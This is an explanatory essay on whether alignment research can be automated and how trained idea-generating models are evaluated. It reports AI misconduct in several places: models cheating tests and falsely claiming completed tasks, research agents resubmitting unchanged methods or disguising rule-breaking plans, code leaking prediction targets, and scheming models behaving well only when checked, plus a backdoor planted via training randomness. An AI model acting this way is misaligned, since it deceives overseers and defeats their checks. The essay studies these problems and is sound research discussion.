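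People can also approve a wrong conclusion when the evidence for it may share a flaw. Suppose a developer thinks a model is as likely to be scheming as not, and that a reassuring study is twice as likely if the model is safe. Ten independent reassuring studies multiply the odds that the model is safe by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability of scheming falls to 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on one assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model is as likely as a safe one to produce reassuring results. The results are then 0.9/1,024 + 0.1 = 0.101 times as likely from a scheming model as from a safe one, and the probability of scheming is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. More studies with the same assumption would barely reduce it. Even if every study were competent, a developer who treated them as independent would underestimate the risk by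 a factor of about 90.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith proposes first automating the parts that are easier to check. The essay distinguishes "number-go-up" research, which people judge by whether a measurement improved, from normal science, which they can test with experiments and proofs, and conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, which they have to judge mostly by thinking about it. Carlsmith considers much alignment research to be normal science, which people have evaluated fairly successfully. Agents could do much of that work first, including experiments on how to supervise conceptual research.

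Bowkis and colleagues reply that work that looks crisp contains many small judgements. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, and the name could reveal to the model that it is being tested. The result would then be worthless, even though the code ran perfectly. Another team could still find this fault by repeating the experiment with a different filename. Carlsmith's order of work therefore seems sensible even if some checks fail, but someone still has to judge what the experiments together imply about a new model.

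### The errors that reviewers leave behind

People make mistakes in alignment research too. In their abstract, Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why agents' mistakes may be harder to find:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those that they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not make, so reviewers don't know to look for them.
- Solutions for very capable systems may depend on arguments that people can't follow.
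- Agents with the same weights, data and training are likely to make the same mistakes, which makes them poor checks on one another.

They also point out that agents can produce more research than people have time to review carefully.

Training on approval can reduce the number of errors while making those that remain harder for reviewers to catch. Suppose that out of 100 reports, 80 are sound, 10 have an obvious error and 10 have a subtle one, and that reviewers catch 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. If training reproduces the mix of reports that reviewers accept, after one round there are 2 obvious errors and 9 subtle ones for every 80 sound reports. After a second round there are 0.4 and 8.1. The share of reports with errors has fallen from 20% to under 10%, but the share of those errors that reviewers would catch has fallen from 45% to 13%.

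In this example, training on approval made the work better, but it also made a clean review much less informative about the errors that remained. The work gets worse only if an error makes a report more attractive to reviewers, as invented statistics did in the reading task. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often that happens in alignment research. They do cite developers' reports of cruder failures, many of which people can still catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples.

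Leike is more hopeful, arguing that evaluating is easier than producing. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* uses conference reviewing as evidence. Four reviewers spend about 12 hours in total on a NeurIPS paper that took more than 1,000 hours to write, yet two committees agree on 77% of decisions. That figure is less impressive given that random decisions would have produced about 65% agreement in 2021.

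The essay also cites 94% agreement about papers chosen for talks or spotlights. If that means agreement on whether each paper should be chosen, random choices would have scored about 94% too, because nearly all papers in the 2021 experiment were chosen by neither committee.

Reviewers who agree may also share blind spots. Leike accepts that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. The essay's example is a backdoor, a hidden way to trigger bad behaviour, which an attacker can plant in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would probably approve the code. Training on approval could cause a similar problem without any intent to deceive.

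Leike's best reply is that if evaluating alignment research were no easier than doing it, a human researcher who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. Bowkis and colleagues agree that people's work has undetected errors, but they dispute that reviewers who can handle human mistakes will do as well with an agent's mistakes.

### Tests that are too dangerous to run

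Other sciences also have poor judges, but later results often correct them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and experiments eventually helped to overturn this belief. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note Griffin wrote for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, explains that this correction may not work for alignment because the most direct test is often the least safe. For example, giving a drug to patients shows whether it works, but a bad drug may kill them. Testing it in a petri dish harms nobody but may reveal little about its effect on patients.

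Researchers who want to make a model more capable can usually get direct feedback on an idea at an acceptable risk by running a benchmark, and they can drop the idea if the score doesn't rise. The corresponding test for alignment would be to release a possibly misaligned superintelligence and see whether it caused a catastrophe. If it did, nobody could use the result to improve the next version. Griffin is therefore partly concerned that agents might improve capabilities faster than anyone can establish that the results are safe.

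This applies to some alignment claims more than others. Researchers can safely test whether a small model flatters users or invents sources. But to predict how a much more capable model will behave when it has real opportunities to do harm, they have to extrapolate from weaker models and staged situations, which is a fuzzy task.

### Training without relying on approval

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for such tasks. One is to train them on related tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then design a better test of whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the agent may learn only to predict their results. Someone also has to judge the new test to find out whether the skill carried over, and judging such work was the original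 difficulty. Researchers would need either a theory that predicts what carries over or a better way to check the harder work.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about learning this by experiment. If the agents are not scheming, researchers can give them increasingly difficult tasks and gather evidence about when good work on easy tasks continues on hard ones. Scheming would undermine this method, because an agent could behave well wherever it expected someone to check.

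A developer could also ask human graders to reward honest ways of reaching conclusions instead of conclusions that seem right. Someone grading a report on how student loans affect university enrolment would check whether the agent looked for contrary evidence, corrected its mistakes and reported its doubts, and would not need to know the answer. Choosing questions that graders have no strong opinions about would reduce their bias.

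An agent might learn only to look open-minded. Graders would give it the same marks as an honest agent until the work became too hard to check. The method therefore needs agents that are broadly honest at the start and stay that way. Researchers could partly test an agent's honesty by training it only on material from before 2020 and comparing its conclusions with later findings. This comparison is better evidence than the graders' marks because it doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

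The other main way is *scalable oversight*, which means using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. A system might break a large question into smaller ones that people can check, or have two agents debate until they narrow their disagreement to a single point. There is some early evidence that this works. Leike cites an experiment in which model-written criticism helped people find 50% more flaws, though the task was not hard for them.

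Bowkis and colleagues identify two gaps in existing methods. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. The answers will also be probabilities with shared sources of error, so they can't be combined by simple logic, as the example of the ten studies shows. They accept that breaking up a question is useful whenever people judge the parts better than the whole. Nobody yet knows how often that is true of alignment research.

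### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

Agents can already do useful alignment research when the target is measurable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in small open models:

- agreeing with a user's mistaken belief
- complying with harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak
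- obeying instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- reward hacking
- hiding uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each proposed a training method, wrote a description of it before seeing any score, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. Another model checked the code against the description and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. For each benchmark, the score was the share of possible improvement that the method achieved:

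share achieved = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A rise from 0.60 to 0.80 on one benchmark achieves 0.5 of the possible improvement, and a rise from 0.50 to 0.90 on another achieves 0.8. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.63. If a third benchmark showed no improvement, the overall score would be zero, so a method could not succeed by doing well on only some benchmarks.

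For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The methods the team selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, an automated audit that stages conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

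For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas, and submitted 30 that covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of 2 points in their scores, the top one would score about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can find many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct comparison.

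The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor and a follow-up review found 39 cases among 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a plan that broke the rules. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, and the team excluded them all from its reported results. The true rate could be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cases.

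In an early test on a more capable model, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an audit of the same ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

These results support Carlsmith's advice about where to begin, but they don't answer the argument by Bowkis and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues cite as a reason for choosing measurable failures. People had already decided which ten failures mattered and how to measure them, and a failure that nobody has thought of has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues add that benchmarks and audits are only proxies for behaviour in real use, that the improvements might not survive further reinforcement learning, and that they checked for lost abilities in only three areas. Stronger researchers with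 more time might also have produced better ideas.

### Which disagreements experiments could settle

A fairly small study could resolve the dispute over the reading task. Researchers could repeat the original human study on the corrected version from Chandna and colleagues, who found that training raises accuracy but did not repeat the human study themselves. They would need about 390 wrong answers from each model, on questions that both got wrong, to have a good chance of detecting a rise in false positives from 40% to 50%. Adding as many right answers would bring the total to 1,560 verdicts. At three minutes each, these would take 78 hours, about half the time that people spent on the original study. If people accepted no more of the trained model's wrong answers than of the other model's, the missing stories would probably explain most of the original reading result. Varying the time limit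 would also show how much of the problem is due to haste.

Testing whether reviewers can catch agents' mistakes in alignment research requires work with a known answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using projects completed after a model's training cutoff, or tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. It would be useful to train some agents on non-experts' approval and others on checkable results. New reviewers would then judge both groups' reports on the completed projects, alongside reports by people, with and without help from AI. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, reviewers will miss a larger share of the errors in reports from the agents trained on approval than in the other reports. If Leike's optimism is justified, reviewers with AI help will find most of the errors in far less time than the research took.

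The same projects could test whether skill carries over from easy tasks to hard ones, and whether an agent trained for honest reporting reaches sound conclusions that its graders did not expect. Bowkis and colleagues also propose hiding errors in a collection of papers and recording which errors reviewers find. If some of the errors affect several papers at once, this would test how well reviewers combine evidence as well as how well they check a single result.

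None of these experiments could show directly that the findings apply to a system more capable than the people judging it. Researchers can repeat the tests as models improve and see whether reviewers' error rates change, but they will still have to extrapolate to such a system. Experiments can't settle how much risk to accept based on that extrapolation, because that is a question of values.

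## Testing whether trained models have better ideas

After training a policy to propose research ideas, developers usually ask a model judge to compare its ideas with the starting model's. The test is circular if this judge has the same biases as the judge that supplied the reward. Suppose language models in general give higher scores to ideas with many named components, and training adds enough components to raise the score from any model judge by 1 point without making the ideas better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1-point gap means a 73% win rate, so a held-out judge from another company would prefer the trained policy's ideas 73% of the time, while a reader without this bias would have no preference.

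The ratings that Gu and colleagues collected suggest that different models judge ideas similarly. A reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings ordered 91.3% of pairs of ideas as Gemini 3.7 Flash did, nearly matching the reward model trained on Gemini's own ratings (91.9%). But it predicted the two PhD researchers' choices only about as well as guessing. If Haiku supplied the reward and Gemini the test, the test would measure almost the same preferences that the policy was trained to satisfy. The models had all scored the ideas on the same seven scales, which probably made their ratings more alike. In a pilot study, their rankings of the ideas for a single request correlated at only 0.51 to 0.62.

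### What each kind of test can rule out

The tests below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The training judge | Training failed to raise the reward | Any flaw in that judge |
| A held-out model | The policy exploited quirks of one judge | Tastes that models share |
| Blind comparison by experts | Only models like the ideas | Ideas that look good and fail |
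| Comparison with what the field went on to do | The ideas are remote from real research | Whether the field chose well |
| Carrying the idea out | The idea does not work | Whether the result was worth having |

The fourth test is not always better than the third, because it counts a good idea as a miss if nobody pursued it. In 2025, Si and colleagues found that scores for model-written ideas fell more than scores for human ones after researchers carried the ideas out. Only the fifth test could have exposed this weakness.

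Most of the trained generators described so far have faced only the first two or three tests.

| Generator | Source of reward | Who evaluated | Ideas carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Judge model trained on citations | Three other models | No |
| Kale and colleagues | Reward model trained on citations | Three other models | No |
| Weng and colleagues | Model trained on review scores | The same model, three experts | No |
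| Goel and colleagues | Rubrics from papers, graded by a copy of the starting model | 25 experts in machine learning, models in other fields | No |
| *EvoIdeator* | Model judge with nine criteria | Another model | No |
| Gu and colleagues | Reward model for each rater, plus a quality judge | The same raters (three models, two researchers) | No |
| Ye and Benton | Weak judge taught by a stronger model | The stronger model | No |
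| *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* | Benchmark results | Benchmark results | Yes |

### Expert votes on 24 systems

*Ideation Arena*, a large expert test, covered 14 general models and five research agents. Each agent had two versions with different base models, for a total of 24 systems. Every system had to propose a new method using only the titles and abstracts of the references in a real paper. Researchers then compared the proposals in pairs without knowing which systems had written them.

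Two experts often disagreed about a pair, but the ranking of systems was stable. When the team recalculated it from random halves of the voters, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the original. Each system took part in 434 to 643 comparisons, enough for individual disagreements to average out. By contrast, the two researchers in the study by Gu and colleagues each made only 30 comparisons against GPT-4.1.

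The test also distinguished between systems that shared a base model. AI-Researcher, an agent built on DeepSeek V3.2, was rated 177 points above the plain model, so on the usual Elo scale it would beat that model about 73% of the time. The other four agents built on DeepSeek V3.2 all ranked below the plain model. The test included none of the generators in the table above, so the votes don't show whether training on citations or rubrics helps.

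Fourteen models judged the same pairs, to test how well they predict experts' choices. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, matched the experts on overall quality 72.6% of the time. The others ranged from 59.5% to 68.8%, and guessing would score 50.6%. The experts' agreement with each other, 56.8%, was calculated differently, so it doesn't show that Gemini is a better judge than a second expert. The models did worst on feasibility, where Gemini matched the experts 64.6% of the time and only two other models did better than 60%. Feasibility was also where experts thought the plans from Goel and colleagues had become worse after training, so a test that relies on model judges is likely to miss this kind of damage.

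Experts may share some of the preferences that a policy learns to exploit. Their ratings of overall quality tracked their ratings of specificity especially closely, and the top systems wrote out formulas, algorithms and experimental plans. Between systems of similar strength, the longer proposal won 53% to 59% of comparisons, depending on the quality being judged. Kale and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their policy's ideas more specific, which might impress a panel like this one whether or not the ideas would work.

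### Proposals compared with next year's papers

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 model-written proposals with what researchers later published. The proposals covered machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. In each area, agents built on six language models searched a paper collection that ended in 2025 and wrote proposals in groups of 300. The team compared each group with 1,136 to 5,188 papers from 2026.

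The first measure is what a proposal cites. For a proposal and a paper, the overlap is

overlap = works cited by both / works cited by either

If a proposal cites 20 works, a paper cites 30 and they share 10, the overlap is 10/40, or 0.25. The measure pairs each proposal with its closest paper and each paper with its closest proposal, and the score is high only if the overlap is high in both directions. The second measure compares ideas. A language model reduces every abstract to five parts, including the problem, the approach and the research plan. A judge model then checks which parts of each paper's idea also appear in any of the five most similar proposals. Rarer kinds of agreement count for more.

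The 2026 papers do not match one another closely on either measure, so Zhong and colleagues use the level of agreement among those papers as the human level. On average, the proposals reached about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas. The next table shows how often a 2026 paper on machine-learning systems had a match when each agent had been assigned a topic.

| Part of the idea | Among other 2026 papers | Among Llama 4 Scout's proposals | Among DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals |
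|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 42.6% | 20.3% | 3.0% |
| Problem | 28.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Approaches are more specific than problems, so even the papers rarely share them, but the proposals score well below the papers on every part. The papers also had an advantage, because each could match any of thousands of other papers but only 300 proposals. To check whether this explained the gap, Zhong and colleagues used two of the models to generate up to 17 times as many proposals. The scores rose slowly and levelled off far below the human level.

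A proposal can differ from the published approach and still be sensible. One 2026 paper is about models that divide their work among many sub-networks, called experts, and lose time loading the ones they need. Its solution is to retrain the component that chooses the experts so that it reuses recent ones. One proposal is instead to predict which experts the model will need and load them early. This counts as a different approach, although either might work.

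Zhong and colleagues therefore had 11 reviewers assess 96 proposals and 96 of the papers without telling them which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers for presentation but 20 points lower for expected success. Proposals that matched no paper scored lower for expected success (46.6) than those that matched one (54.2). Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than opportunities researchers had overlooked.

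That conclusion is plausible but not secure. The overall ratings of the two groups hardly differed (37.9 and 39.2). Reviewers also labelled the proposals as AI-generated in 86% of their reviews, so many of them were not really judging blind. And the papers came from completed projects, which probably explains part of the gap in expected success.

Comparing models' ideas with researchers' ideas is a poor way to rank the models, at least by these reviewers' standards. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and got 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5. In *Ideation Arena* too, experts did not rank the systems whose proposals most resembled the real paper any higher. The comparison is better evidence of how a model's choices differ from researchers' than of which model has better ideas.

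### The habit of connecting things

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked more closely at those differences. They took 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications* and identified four to eight earlier works behind each one. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and had each model propose an idea. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted the human and model ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method. Its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample of 150 papers.

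The claim that separate lines of work should be connected was the starting point for 12.1% of the human ideas and for 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main contribution of 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. Human researchers more often replaced one faulty component or separated two things that earlier work had confused. The task may explain some of the difference, since giving a model a handful of papers and telling it to find gaps across them encourages it to connect them. But the results were similar with other prompts and with fuller summaries of the earlier papers.

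The share of Qwen3-8B's ideas based on connecting separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1% when the model reasoned before answering. For the same paper, ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were also more similar to each other than to the human idea.

Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, which starts with a narrow range of ideas. This leaves reinforcement learning few unusual ideas to reward, and training can narrow the range further.

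### Rewarding ideas by running them

Basing the reward on experimental results avoids the circularity, because the results do not depend on whether a judge likes the proposal. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, a language model turns each idea into changes to existing code, and a cluster of processors runs the experiment. One task is to train a small language model as well as possible in 25 minutes. The other is to improve a method for teaching mathematics to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the reward is the model's accuracy on test problems. An idea whose code fails receives a reward of 0.

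The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 with GRPO, using groups of 128 ideas for the first task and 256 for the second. On the mathematics task, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds. But the unmodified method scored 0.480, so the average idea was worse than changing nothing. If every idea whose code ran had only matched the unmodified method, an increase from 53% to 71% in the share that ran would have produced the same rise. The whole gain could therefore have come from proposing ideas that were easier to code.

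Ideas that followed longer reasoning more often failed to run, and the policy's reasoning became much shorter during training. On the first task, the number of ideas that made one of two simple changes rose from 51 of 128 in the first round to 119 of 128 in the last. The changes were swapping one standard layer for another and averaging the model's parameters over time. The best idea per round did not improve as training went on. The researchers briefly tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, but saw no clear benefit.

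Evolutionary search used the same experiments differently. It showed a model the earlier ideas and their results and asked for new ones. This raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student who had tackled the same problem in a Stanford course. On the first task, it cut the time to reach a target from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

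### Keeping a range of methods

Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, trained a policy for improving software and recommender systems, which choose what to show each user. They used records of past code changes because running every idea during training would have been expensive. They first trained the policy to imitate changes that had worked. They then trained it with GRPO, using rewards from a second model that had learned from past successes and failures to predict whether a change would help.

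The final test involved running the ideas on an industrial recommender system. The policy's top-ranked idea improved the system's training measure in 68% of cases, compared with 32% for human experts and 31% for GPT-5.5. The policy had an advantage over GPT-5.5 because it had learned from records of this kind of system. The result is still much stronger evidence of useful ideas than a win rate from model judges.

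GRPO narrowed the range of methods here too. On a public benchmark, the most common family of methods made up 41.5% of ideas before GRPO and 62.1% afterwards. The vocabulary stayed almost as varied, so a check on wording would have missed the change. A more accurate reward model made the problem worse, with the leading family's share rising from 49.1% to 62.5% as the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 55% to 83%. The favoured methods did tend to do better, and a more accurate reward model rewarded them more consistently.

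To correct this, Zou and colleagues reduce the reward for families that usually score well:

corrected reward = reward − β × s × z

β sets the strength of the correction, and s is the standard deviation of rewards in the group. The last term, z, is how far the family's usual reward lies above or below the average family's, in standard deviations. The best idea from each family keeps its original reward. If β is 0.5, s is 0.2 and z is 1, the deduction is 0.1. If two ideas from a favoured family score 0.90 and 0.80, the first stays at 0.90 and the second falls to 0.70. An idea from an average family that scores 0.75 then ranks above the second.

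With the correction, the leading family's share fell to 33.5%, below where it had started. In the industrial test, the added variety left the top-ranked idea's success rate about the same (69%) but raised the chance that at least one of the top three succeeded from 79% to 83%, a small gain when the developers could try several ideas.

### A thousand papers to improve on

Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Scientist World*, built a much broader set of tests by having agents turn 1,000 AI papers into small research problems. The agents reproduce each paper's method and fix rules such as the data and model size. A new method is scored by how much it improves on the original. Half of the measurements stay hidden so that a solution cannot simply fit the visible ones. Such precautions are necessary because models can exploit measured rewards too. In early versions of the pre-training task in *Towards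 Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, models several times changed the code in ways that leaked the words they were supposed to predict.

On ten of the problems, leading models that had not seen the original method beat it in 74% of attempts. They ran many experiments per attempt and revised their ideas, so the 74% reflects the whole research process, not just the first proposal. The problems were also smaller than those the original methods were designed for. Even so, the result shows that current models can often find methods that work when they can test their ideas.

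Lu and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to propose ideas. It first imitated 1,000 examples of reasoning and ideas from other models' attempts, then learned by GRPO from 1,500 ideas whose results were already known. For each of ten new test papers, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out one idea from each stage of training. A score of 0 means the idea performed as well as the paper's original method, and 100 is the average size of the difference that a group of leading models made.

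| Stage | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41 | 52 |
| After imitation | 84 | 63 |
| After GRPO | 106 | 90 |

The same model carried out every idea, so differences in coding skill can't explain the improvement. But with one run per idea on ten papers, a few lucky results could account for much of it. Imitation also produced about two thirds of the rise in the median, so the part due to reward is even less certain. The study reports no measure of how varied the ideas were.

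### Research without a score to raise

The way Lu and colleagues chose their papers shows that this kind of reward works only when the idea is a method, someone has already decided what to measure, and the answer arrives within hours or days. They began with 124,816 papers and removed weak ones, along with those that mainly contributed a theory, a benchmark, a dataset or a single finding. From the remaining 21,354, they favoured good papers whose experiments needed few resources.

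Running experiments can therefore reward a faster training method or a more accurate classifier, but not recognising that accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. A new explanation of known results may have no score to improve. Studies of patients or students take too long and need people's consent, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. Chen and colleagues found that human ideas were spread more widely than models' ideas across explanation, measurement and the study of risks, much of which these experiments cannot test.

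A policy trained on problems with a measurable score might learn something that also helps with problems that lack one. The three projects have not tested this, because they evaluated their trained policies only on other problems with scores.
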